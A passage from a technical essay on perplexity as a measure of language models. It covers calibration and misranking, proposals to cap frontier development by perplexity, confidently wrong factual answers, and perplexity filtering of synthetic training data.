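The opposite error is also possible, because making a hesitant model more confident can improve its perplexity even if it also becomes considerably less accurate. If the first model is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.6, its log-perplexity is 0.551. A second model with a confidence of 0.9 needs an accuracy of only about 80% to match that.

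| Accuracy | Confidence | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.714 | 2.04 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 0.765 | 2.15 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.551 | 1.74 |
| 82% | 0.9 | 0.501 | 1.65 |

In the first two rows, the model with the lower perplexity has 50% accuracy, while the other has 70%. In the last two, the lower-perplexity model has 82% and the other has 90%.

The logarithm causes this asymmetry. Raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.999 lowers the loss by only about 0.1, but lowering it from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the loss by 4.6. A model that always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.999 and is right 90% of the time has a log-perplexity of 0.692, almost the same as the 0.693 of a model that always gives each of the two options a probability of one half. If a model gives its chosen answers a probability of 1, a single error makes its perplexity infinite.

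Whether this is a flaw depends on what perplexity is used for. Perplexity rewards confidence that matches accuracy. The model with 70% accuracy loses because it is overconfident. If it made the same choices with a confidence of 0.7, its log-perplexity would fall to 0.611 and it would beat the coin flipper. The model with 90% accuracy loses because it is underconfident, and with a confidence of 0.9 its log-perplexity would be 0.325.

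In this simplified setting, perplexity always ranks two calibrated models by accuracy, so any misranking comes from miscalibration. Someone with a small answer key could correct for this by adjusting each model's confidence before comparing the models, but they could also use the key to measure accuracy directly.

A real model's confidence varies from question to question, and there may be no single value of $\gamma$ that reproduces both its accuracy and its perplexity. The formula therefore shows how selecting a model by perplexity can lead to the wrong choice, but finding out when it does requires an experiment.

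### Parity on familiar and longer strings

Veličković and colleagues ran that experiment on parity, a task whose simple rule is hard for Transformers to extend to longer inputs. The model reads a string of bits and must output 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. For example, the right answer is 0 for 01010 and 1 for 11010.

They trained a Transformer for 5,000 steps on strings of up to 16 bits, saving a checkpoint (a copy of the model) every 100 steps. They tested these checkpoints on new strings of the same lengths and on strings of 128 bits. For each checkpoint, they recorded log-perplexity, average entropy and the micro-F1 score, which equals accuracy when every question has one correct answer and the model gives one answer.

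On familiar lengths, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so selecting the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity would have worked well. Still, if the two measures followed a joint normal distribution, ranking by perplexity would put about 11% of pairs of checkpoints in the wrong order.

On 128-bit strings, checkpoints with higher perplexity tended to be more accurate. The most accurate checkpoint had one of the highest perplexities and one of the lowest entropies, so it was also among the most confident. This fits the explanation from the formula, in which each mistake by a confident model raises its perplexity sharply, even if it makes fewer mistakes.

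The strong negative correlation on familiar lengths is partly a result of the design, because all the checkpoints come from one training run and training usually improves both accuracy and perplexity. On much longer strings, confidence can change perplexity without changing accuracy. For example, a model that is right half the time has a log-perplexity of 0.693 if its confidence is 0.5 and 1.204 if its confidence is 0.9. The experiment is good evidence that a perplexity ranking can fail when the test differs from the training data, but it doesn't show that the ranking usually reverses.

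### OpenAI's proposal to track models by perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, posted on November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposed that AI developers use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. The post included measurements that OpenAI had previously kept private. OpenAI measures how well its base models, before the later stages of training, predict a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it held out of training, so the scored texts are not the models' own answers.

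*OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), an article from the German AI news site KIberblick, lists the main figures. The table's perplexities are based on the assumption that the logarithms are natural, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Usable chain-of-thought reasoning |
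| A more recent model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Major results on open mathematics problems |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Further major abilities, not yet known |

The differences look small because they are averages per token. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of a token from about 0.40 to 0.47. Over a file of 1,000 tokens, this makes the whole text about $10^{65}$ times as probable.

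Pachocki bases his argument on the link between prediction and compression. A program can use a model's predictions to store text in fewer bits, because a token to which the model assigns probability $q$ needs about $-\log_2 q$ bits. A log-perplexity of 0.76 corresponds to about 1.1 bits per token. In his view, most modern AI methods use an intelligence that comes from training such a compressor on very large amounts of data, so progress in compression is central to progress in AI.

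According to KIberblick, he also argues on practical grounds that task-specific benchmarks soon become too easy, while perplexity has remained the same yardstick for years and drops in it have reliably preceded new abilities. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing mathematics problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and doubts that methods for aligning and monitoring models will improve as quickly.

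He therefore proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not go below a given limit until their ability to understand and monitor their models had reached a specific milestone. They would then set the next limit.

OpenAI's data suggest that this could matter soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the company's data on 13 models for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about three years at the earlier rate and between five and six months at the recent rate.

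The acceleration might be partly an artifact of the measurement, a concern that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of held-out data. He also mentions a worry that the figures may not correct for the tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o, which would make older and newer models harder to compare.

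### Why perplexity can compare models when it can't judge answers

The failures with single answers don't rule out OpenAI's use of perplexity, because OpenAI measures it on code that is fixed in advance. A model can't lower its perplexity on that code by being confident in its own mistakes.

Using the same text for every model also removes differences in difficulty, just as comparing repeated answers to one problem does. The text's length and phrasing are also the same for every model.

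Averaging hides a wrong digit in a single solution, but it helps when comparing models, where the question isn't whether any one token is right. Suppose the difference between two models' log-probabilities for a token has a standard deviation of 1 across tokens, and that the tokens are independent. Over 200 tokens, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.07, nearly half the gap between GPT-4's 0.91 and the later model's 0.76. Over a million tokens, the standard error is 0.001.

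Calibration should also be less of a problem, as long as the test resembles the training data. Pretraining minimizes log-perplexity directly, so it penalizes both overconfidence and underconfidence on such text. The parity experiment supports this, since perplexity ranked the checkpoints well on lengths similar to those in training. It also suggests that OpenAI's measure, which uses code from an existing codebase, may be a poor test of how models will do on research problems unlike anything in their training data.

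There is reasonably good evidence that stronger models have lower perplexity. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that researchers can use pretraining loss, which is equivalent to perplexity, to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

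### Progress that perplexity doesn't measure

The main difficulty is that developers continue to improve a model after pretraining. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains a model on tasks by rewarding it for doing them well. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage. KIberblick reports that Pachocki acknowledges the same limitation, since chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what models can do without lowering their perplexity.

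OpenAI released GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 almost three years apart, but according to Mowshowitz they have nearly the same log-perplexity. He concludes that most of the company's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Under a limit based on perplexity alone, the two models would have counted as about equally capable.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), tried to estimate how much progress a limit on perplexity would allow. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured each base model's log-perplexity on text dated after the models' training data ended, and adjusted for differences in tokenization. He measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general capability score.

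He then fitted a linear equation:

$$\text{ECI} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{log-perplexity} + \beta_2 \times \text{release date}$$

The last coefficient, $\beta_2$, measures how fast models improve when log-perplexity stays the same. It was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at fixed perplexity was about 52% as fast (interval from 35% to 75%).

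The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in ECI, but this figure includes the effect of release date, so it doesn't show how well perplexity alone predicts ability. The sample of 19 models is also small, and a few laboratories with unusually good post-training methods could influence the result. Ivanov reports that restricting the data to one laboratory could change the estimate considerably, though 52% stayed within the margin of error.

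If the result applies to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, because companies would have more reason to put money and researchers into whatever the cap didn't restrict. Ivanov is unsure how well the estimate would hold under a cap, and notes that halving the speed might still be worthwhile.

Critics of OpenAI's figures suggested that perplexity on code might exaggerate recent progress, because developers now train models more heavily on code. But Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code and a mixture of other material, and his estimate hardly depended on which he used.

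Perplexity may be a better guide to what models can do without writing out their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that base-model perplexity correlates strongly with this ability after fine-tuning. This makes sense because a base model predicts each token of a fixed text without first writing any reasoning of its own.

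A difference of this kind might also explain why general measures of ability, including ECI, don't show the acceleration seen in OpenAI's perplexity. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article from a Swedish technology site, reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model could then become much better at predicting text without improving as much on tasks where it can reason at length.

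It is also unclear which abilities will appear at which perplexity. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objects that nobody predicted this even for the models OpenAI has already measured. Pachocki's figures match abilities to perplexities after the fact, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. Text is also predictable only up to a limit, and nobody knows where that limit is. According to KIberblick, Pachocki warns that close to the limit, a small improvement in perplexity could correspond to a large increase in ability.

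A company could also raise its model's perplexity on purpose. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity on such text is infinite, but it could otherwise be as capable as any other model. Developers who relied on perplexity to enforce a limit would have to check for less obvious versions of this trick.

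## Confident false answers to factual questions

The answer to a factual question is often only a few tokens long, so each token's probability strongly affects the average. If a model answers "Pacific Ocean" and gives the two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.99, the perplexity is 1.06, whether or not the answer is correct. Low perplexity on such an answer means that the model is confident in the answer itself. This is evidence that the answer is correct only if models are seldom confident in false answers.

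*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025) examine cases in which a model gives a false answer with high certainty, although it answers the same question correctly under another prompt.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

Both studies use short general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. To test whether a model knows an answer, the researchers show it three sample questions with answers, then collect six answers to the new question, one by greedy decoding and five by sampling. The model counts as knowing the answer only if all six match the answer key exactly. In *HACK*, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters passed this test on about 66% of the TriviaQA questions and 32% of those from Natural Questions. On nearly all the rest, none of the six answers matched.

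The researchers then asked the known questions again with a different opening and only one sample question. In one opening, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, two students called Alice and Bob need only a passing grade on a test. *HACK* also added ordinary requests for help and instructions to be accurate, for a total of 56 prompts in its main experiments on certainty.

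Even an instruction to be truthful could change a correct answer to a wrong one. Mistral-7B correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but answered "Pacific Ocean" when instructed to keep its replies grounded in facts. Across four types of prompt, the models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 14% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly.

To check the knowledge test, Simhi and colleagues tried steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to move them toward those typical of true answers. Steering corrected 7% to 23% of the errors on known questions, compared with 2% to 7% on questions the model had never answered correctly. This supports the distinction between the two groups, though most errors on known questions remained.

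### Measuring certainty and setting a threshold

The two studies measure certainty in three ways:

- **Token probability** is the probability of the first token of the answer, after skipping introductory words such as "The answer is".
- **Probability difference** is the gap between the two most probable candidates for that token.
- **Semantic entropy** measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers repeatedly. A second model groups the answers by meaning, and the entropy is low if most of the probability falls in one group.

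None of these is perplexity, which would cover every token of the answer. The first token can also be misleading, since a high probability for "New" doesn't show whether the model is sure of New York or New Delhi. *HACK* reports that highly certain errors tended to begin with shorter tokens, for unknown reasons. This may be because short tokens begin many different answers, but that wouldn't explain the errors that also have low semantic entropy.

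To separate certain answers from uncertain ones, the researchers choose the threshold $t$ that minimizes the number of misclassified answers:

$$\text{wrong answers with certainty above } t \;+\; \text{right answers with certainty below } t$$

The threshold for certainty is calculated from equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Errors are rare in the full data, so using the natural proportions would lower the threshold, and more errors would count as certain.

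*HACK* found that, on average, 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions were above the threshold, depending on the model, the measure and the question set. The earlier study found 10% to 40%. The table shows results for three of the six models in *HACK*, averaged over seven groups of prompts. "Instruct" marks models trained further to follow instructions.

| Measure | Questions | Mistral | Mistral-Instruct | Gemma-Instruct |
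|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | TriviaQA | 17.6% | 22.4% | 24.8% |
| Token probability | Natural Questions | 39.6% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| Probability difference | TriviaQA | 18.1% | 21.8% | 22.9% |
| Probability difference | Natural Questions | 42.1% | 27.2% | 29.0% |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 11.2% | 22.8% | 20.7% |
| Semantic entropy | Natural Questions | 20.0% | 31.2% | 24.0% |

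These are percentages of errors, not of all answers. If a model gets 10% of its known questions wrong and 30% of those errors are highly certain, it gives a highly certain wrong answer to 3% of the questions it knows.

The threshold for "highly certain" also differs between models. With the child's prompt on TriviaQA, Mistral's threshold was a token probability of only 0.5, and about 20% of its errors were above it. The instruct version is more worrying, because about 20% of its errors had a probability of 0.9 or higher. Errors from the larger, 27-billion-parameter Gemma model were about as certain as those from the 9-billion-parameter one.

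### Why certainty can still be informative

In both studies, correct answers had higher certainty than wrong ones overall. Many wrong answers can still have high certainty, as the following invented counts show. In this example, a model answers 1,000 questions that it is able to answer correctly, and one threshold separates high-certainty answers from low-certainty ones.

| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold | Total |
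|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Here 80% of the right answers are above the threshold, compared with 25% of the wrong ones. An answer above it is right 97% of the time, and an answer below it 71% of the time. Certainty is therefore a useful signal, but it doesn't distinguish a quarter of the errors from right answers. Withholding every answer below the threshold would remove 75 of the 100 errors, but also 180 right answers. A higher threshold might catch some of the other 25 errors, but it would also withhold more right answers.

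The highly certain errors tended to recur on the same questions under different prompts. For each pair of prompt groups, Simhi and colleagues calculated the overlap by dividing the number of questions with such an error under both by the number with one under either. On Natural Questions, the overlap averaged 13% to 41%, depending on the model and measure, compared with 4% to 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. The least certain errors also overlapped more than expected by chance, though less than the most certain ones. Some of the overlap may therefore arise because a question tends to produce similar certainty under different prompts.

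Grading mistakes could inflate the share of highly certain errors, because a right answer that the grader marks wrong will probably be a confident one. Exact matching can be much too strict on open-ended questions. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that exact matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. Simhi and colleagues guarded against this by using rules for synonyms and near matches to discard between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors. They also checked 40 apparent errors from the knowledge test by hand and found only one that was correct, though with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as 13%.

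The researchers also provoked these errors deliberately by changing the prompt. The percentages don't show how often highly certain errors occur in ordinary use.

### How well existing methods catch these errors

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* tested three methods that withhold uncertain answers and found that they left a substantial share of errors in place. The worst of them measured certainty by how much repeated answers differed. The poor results are partly due to the test design, because the test cases were highly certain errors and these methods are designed to catch answers with low certainty.

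*HACK* also tested methods that don't rely on a certainty score, measuring the share of highly certain errors that each method handled successfully. Special prompts, including one that asks the model to reflect on its answer, did worst, below the certainty-based methods. Linear probes, which try to detect errors from the model's activations, did better and performed almost as well on these errors as they did overall. The best method was a probe trained on a set in which Simhi and colleagues had raised the share of highly certain errors to 65%. It beat the existing methods by 1% to 5% but still missed many of the errors.

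The probes' success suggests that a model's activations contain information about these errors that its output probabilities don't. But training a probe requires examples with known answers, and one of perplexity's main advantages is that it doesn't need them.

### Lower perplexity with fewer correct facts

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) compared perplexity with factual accuracy in longer texts. Differentially private training limits how much any single record in the training data can affect the model, by capping each record's contribution and adding random noise. A number called epsilon ($\varepsilon$) sets the strength of the guarantee. Apart from a small permitted chance of failure, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, so a smaller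 $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy.

They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. GPT-J's original training data contained nothing from after 2020, so they could include 231 science articles and 124 articles about AI that it had not seen. They trained one version without differential privacy, one with $\varepsilon = 16$ and one with $\varepsilon = 8$. They then had each version write text from the titles of these articles, usually 80 or 90 words.

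They scored the texts with FactScore, an automatic measure of factual accuracy. A language model splits each text into short claims and checks every claim against the real Wikipedia article. The score is the percentage of claims that the article supports.

| Version of GPT-J | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
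| Fine-tuned with $\varepsilon = 16$ | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with $\varepsilon = 8$ | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Privacy removed much of the gain from fine-tuning on the science topics and most or all of it on the AI topics. Human judges checked claims from 30 of the AI articles and also found less support for claims when privacy was used. Among the texts with higher FactScores, they found support in the source for 54% of the claims without privacy and 32% with $\varepsilon = 16$. But the judges and the automatic checker often disagreed about which claims had support, so the exact scores are uncertain.

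One plot shows that on many science topics, texts from the private version with $\varepsilon = 16$ had lower average perplexity than texts from the version without privacy, even though the private version had a lower average factual score. Selecting the version by perplexity would often have favored the less accurate one.

A second plot shows the perplexity and FactScore of every text on the science topics. Some low-perplexity texts had low factual scores, and some high-perplexity texts had high ones. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that lower perplexity doesn't predict better accuracy, but they give no correlation coefficient, so a weak relationship is possible. They also don't specify which model computed the perplexities. If each version computed the perplexity of its own texts, the difference in perplexity between versions could come from the model doing the computing as well as from the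 texts.

The lower perplexity is surprising because private training also made the models less certain how real articles would continue. A likely explanation is that a model can be unsure about a real article and still write simple, predictable sentences of its own. For example, the private models described AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that designs algorithms, as a video game, and one repeatedly wrote that the game had two types of enemies. That sentence would be ordinary in an article about a video game, so a model could easily give it low perplexity.

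Private training also changed which claims the models repeated. On AI topics, the model trained with $\varepsilon = 8$ repeated 174 supported claims and 509 unsupported ones across different texts, compared with 242 and 494 for the model trained without privacy. Most of the change was the drop in supported claims. On science topics, repeated unsupported claims also rose, from 560 to 633.

### Misconceptions as probable text

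Simhi and colleagues study only questions that the model can answer, which leaves out cases where it has learned the wrong answer, such as the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Suppose 70 of 100 training sentences on some question give a popular wrong answer and 30 give the right one. A model that reproduces these proportions exactly gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.7. If each answer is a single token, the wrong one has a perplexity of 1.43 and the right one 3.33. More training on the same text wouldn't correct the model, because it already matches the proportions in that text.

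A model or its user can recheck the steps of a written mathematical solution, but a short factual answer such as "Pacific Ocean" can only be checked against another source. Wrong answers in mathematics may also be more varied than wrong factual answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when models made confident errors on AIME problems, they often had no single stable wrong answer.

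On GPQA's science questions, by contrast, GPT-4.1 often repeated the same errors. Several people ran the tests independently, and in 28% of the cases the model was confidently wrong in every person's runs. Some of these may be mistakes in the answer key, and some of the agreement between runs may come from a preference for an option's position. When the researchers shuffled the options, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini kept the same majority answer on only 35% of the questions.

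### Errors that repeat across samples

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats when sampled again. They took a model's wrong answers to science and trivia questions and sampled 15 more answers to each question. They call an error self-consistent if all 15 have the same meaning as the original. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that were not self-consistent, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

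Token probabilities were much worse at detecting self-consistent errors than other errors. Across four models and two sets of questions, the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones was between 0.46 and 0.63 for self-consistent errors and between 0.65 and 0.86 for the others. In two of the eight comparisons, the AUROC for self-consistent errors was below 0.5, so a wrong answer was more likely than not to have a higher probability score than a right one.

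Tan and colleagues suggest that misconceptions in the training data may cause these errors, but they didn't test this. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Widely shared misconceptions should affect both models, so the small overlap counts against them as a complete explanation, though the much larger Llama model may have avoided the errors because it knows more. The small overlap also makes a second model useful as a check. Adding information from another model's activations raised the AUROC of a probe for Llama3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87.

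A more accurate model can make more of these errors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three models on questions about financial data and sampled eight further answers to each question. Qwen3-8B was the most accurate, with 69.9% of its answers correct, but 19% of its answers were wrong and unanimous. Llama-3.1-8B was the least accurate, with 60.1% correct, and 5% of its answers were wrong and unanimous. About five in eight of Qwen's errors were unanimous, compared with one in eight of Llama's.

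Models also repeat errors in mathematics, and step-by-step reasoning seems to make repeats more common among the remaining errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off and calculated, for each problem, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers were the same. With the 8-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised this chance from 38% to 51% on MATH-500 and from 65% to 77% on GPQA. The GPQA figures are higher partly because each question has only three wrong options, so random wrong choices would agree a third of the time.

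The chance rose for both models on all five benchmarks. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so they had fewer errors to repeat. But in one case with the 8-billion-parameter model, Althoubi found that a higher log-probability for the answer went with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on.

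## Perplexity filters for synthetic data, and the checks used instead

Confident errors do more damage when another model is trained on them. Developers often filter model-written text by perplexity before training on it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists this as a typical stage in preparing synthetic data, along with removing near-duplicates, checking the format and scoring the text with another model. The perplexity filter is meant to discard text that is incoherent or improbable under the model used to measure perplexity. It isn't meant to check correctness, though it might still make the data more accurate.

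### From web pages to model-written text

Perplexity filtering began as a way to clean web pages, and the best evidence for it still comes from that use. For each language, *CCNet* (2019) trained a 5-gram model, which predicts each token from the four before it, on Wikipedia text. It then divided web text by perplexity into a head, a middle and a tail. The head was the part to keep because it had the lowest perplexity and so was closest to Wikipedia.

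Marion and colleagues (2023) compared several measures of how difficult a text is for a model and concluded that perplexity was the best for choosing training data. Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) followed up in *Perplexed by Perplexity* by testing which range of perplexity to keep. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on a random part of a text collection and used that model to score the rest. They then trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on either all of the remaining text or a selected half. The table gives average scores on 33 tasks, and separately on the tasks that involve symbolic problem solving. A score of 0 matches guessing and 100 is perfect.

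| Collection and model size | Text kept | Average, unfiltered → filtered | Symbolic problems, unfiltered → filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile, 1 billion | Highest-perplexity half | 13.73 → 15.62 | 3.53 → 3.36 |
| The Pile, 3 billion | Highest-perplexity half | 18.63 → 20.67 | 4.88 → 2.91 |
| Dolma, 1 billion | Middle half | 13.84 → 15.35 | 3.58 → 3.44 |
| Dolma, 3 billion | Middle half | 19.20 → 19.79 | 4.40 → 3.30 |

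Both selections left out the text with the lowest perplexity, which is the text CCNet preferred. Much of the difference comes from the scoring models. CCNet's model gave low perplexity to text that reads like Wikipedia, whereas the model used by Ankner and colleagues gave it to text typical of the collection being filtered. The Pile consists mostly of curated sources, while about 81% of Dolma comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so Dolma's highest-perplexity text probably contained more junk than the Pile's.

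Filtering raised the average score in all four cases, and the filtered models matched the unfiltered ones after as little as 69% of the training steps. But the symbolic score, the closest one to mathematics, fell every time. The symbolic scores are all near chance, so the drops may be noise. Filtering also made the 1-billion-parameter models worse at predicting held-out text from the original collections, even though it improved their average task scores. On the Pile, perplexity rose from 7.83 to 8.51.

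Faster filters can work as well as perplexity on web text. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) scores a document by the mean and standard deviation of its tokens' frequencies in the whole collection. This takes less than a thousandth of the time of perplexity filtering, and it gave the highest average across 20 benchmarks. Other filters compare two models instead of setting a limit on one model's perplexity. *TuneShift-KD* (2026) uses the difference in perplexity between models to select synthetic text for passing on specialized knowledge.

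Recent pipelines apply the older idea of perplexity filtering with few changes. *AM-Thinking-v1* (Ji, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters from a team at the Chinese company Beike. The team used an earlier model of their own, of the same size, to compute the perplexity of model-written responses, and discarded those above a fixed but unstated threshold. They also removed responses in which a phrase repeats several times in a row, which a perplexity limit would tend to miss because repetition is easy to predict.

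Yu, Yan and colleagues (*SynthCoder*, 2025) discarded the 5% of examples with the lowest perplexity and the 5% with the highest. Despite the name, the code they filtered came from public repositories, so people presumably wrote most of it. They trained two models and used each one's base model to score the code for it, so the two training sets differed.

In *BhashaKritika*, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) applied a filter much like CCNet's to 540 billion tokens of synthetic text in Indian languages. They also used a 5-gram model and set a separate threshold for each language, by default the 80th percentile of perplexity on held-out validation text.

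No published test seems to isolate the perplexity filter's effect in any of these three pipelines, for example through an ablation (training the same model with and without the filter) or a count of errors before and after filtering. Yu and colleagues' ablations concern how they hid parts of the code for the model to fill in and how they discouraged repetition. AM-Thinking-v1 scored 85.3% on AIME 2024, but this reflects the whole pipeline, including answer checking and reinforcement learning.

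### What the filter removes and what it leaves

Yu and colleagues cut text with very low perplexity because the model has already mastered its content, so training on it teaches little. They also cut text with very high perplexity because it is far from what the base model has seen and tends to contain more errors. The low end can also include boilerplate and repetition, and the high end can include garbled text, unusual notation, and correct solutions to hard problems.

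The argument about high-perplexity text is more convincing for text that people wrote, because a model's wrong solutions tend to be predictable too. Figures from Manoj and colleagues suggest that a fluency filter may have little to remove from synthetic text. Their cutoff, the 80th percentile of perplexity on validation text, would discard a fifth of any text that resembled the validation text. But their whole pipeline, including several other filters, discarded only about 1% to 5% of each kind of synthetic text, so most of that text must have been more predictable than the validation text.

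The mathematics data was made by rewriting problems with verified solutions as textbook sections, on the assumption that the results would stay correct. If the rewriting changed "so the total is 48" to "so the total is 46", a 5-gram model could not detect the error, because the four words before the number don't determine it.

Even a filter that works well can't remove many errors if it discards little text. Let $e$ be the share of wrong solutions before filtering, $d$ the share of all solutions that the filter discards, and $w$ the share of the discarded solutions that are wrong. The share of wrong solutions afterwards is

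$$e' = \frac{e - dw}{1-d}$$

Suppose 10% of the solutions are wrong and the filter discards the 5% with the highest perplexity. If errors are twice as common among the discarded solutions as in the whole set, $w$ is 0.2 and the error rate falls only from 10% to 9.5%. If every discarded solution is wrong, it falls to 5.3%. Discarding more solutions could lower the error rate further, but the filter would then be removing solutions in the range where correct and incorrect ones have similar perplexities.

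### Why one threshold misleads across subjects

A single perplexity threshold can also change the mix of subjects in a dataset. In *Mixture-of-Skills*, Wu, Vu and colleagues (2024) measured the average perplexity of training answers in four areas, before and after fine-tuning three models on all four. They divide the perplexity after training by the perplexity before, and treat a higher ratio as a sign that the material is harder to learn.

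| Training data | Qwen1.5-0.5B | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.18 (0.70) | 5.85 (0.39) | 5.65 (0.52) |
| Medicine | 8.38 (0.53) | 8.60 (0.34) | 5.86 (0.43) |
| General chat | 6.05 (0.66) | 9.66 (0.36) | 4.25 (0.59) |
| Language-processing tasks | 37.70 (0.21) | 49.28 (0.10) | 29.79 (0.14) |

For Qwen and Gemma, mathematics started with the lowest perplexity and improved the least, so low perplexity was not a sign of easy material. LLaMA was an exception, since general chat had both the lowest perplexity and the highest ratio.

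The ratio depends on more than difficulty. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so text that starts at 4 has less room to improve than text that starts at 40. The language-processing tasks also made up about 60% of the examples, and their answers averaged ten words. Much of the improvement on these tasks may have come from the model learning the expected format.

The starting perplexities alone show the problem with using the same threshold for every subject. With Gemma as the scoring model, a limit of 8 would keep a typical mathematics answer and discard a typical medical or chat answer, whatever their quality. Because digits are usually easier to predict than words, a mathematics answer with an error is more likely to pass than an awkward but accurate paragraph about medicine.

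AM-Thinking-v1's training data covers mathematics, code, science, instruction following and general chat, yet Ji and colleagues mention only one perplexity threshold. Setting a percentile cutoff for each subject, as Manoj and colleagues do for each language, would preserve the mix of subjects, but it still wouldn't separate right answers from wrong ones within a subject.

### Matching a known answer

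In mathematics, developers can check the final answer if they have an answer key. Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) did this in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* for OpenMathReasoning, a dataset of 540,000 problems from an online forum. They had two reasoning models generate up to 32 solutions per problem and kept those that reached the expected answer. A third model decided whether two answers were equivalent, such as 1/2 and 0.5. Filtering cut the dataset from 5.2 million solutions to 3.2 million.

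Writing the solutions takes most of the compute. With a limit of 16,384 tokens each, 32 solutions can take up to about half a million tokens, while computing perplexity takes one pass over existing text. Checking only the final answer also lets through solutions that reach it by faulty steps or match a mistake in the answer key.

Moshkov and colleagues had extracted an answer from the forum for only 190,000 of the problems. Another 90,000 had no extracted answer, and 260,000 were proof questions that a model had converted into questions with a final answer. For these 350,000 problems, about 65% of the total, they used the most common answer among the generated solutions as the key that solutions had to match. If the models usually make the same mistake on a problem, this procedure keeps the solutions with that mistake and discards the correct ones.

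Published answer keys can be wrong too. Ji and colleagues compared each key with the most common answer from DeepSeek-R1. If the two differed, they asked OpenAI's o4-mini, and if it agreed with DeepSeek-R1, they replaced the key with DeepSeek-R1's answer. This can fix a wrong key, but it can also replace a correct key with a wrong one when both models make the same error.

### Requiring the samples to agree

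Newly invented problems have no answer key. Manem, Brahma and colleagues (2025), in *SAND-Math*, had DeepSeek-R1 write 23,437 problems and then solve each one again. They generated only two new solutions per problem and kept the problems where both reached the same answer. This left 17,578 problems, or 75%, though they report 74%.

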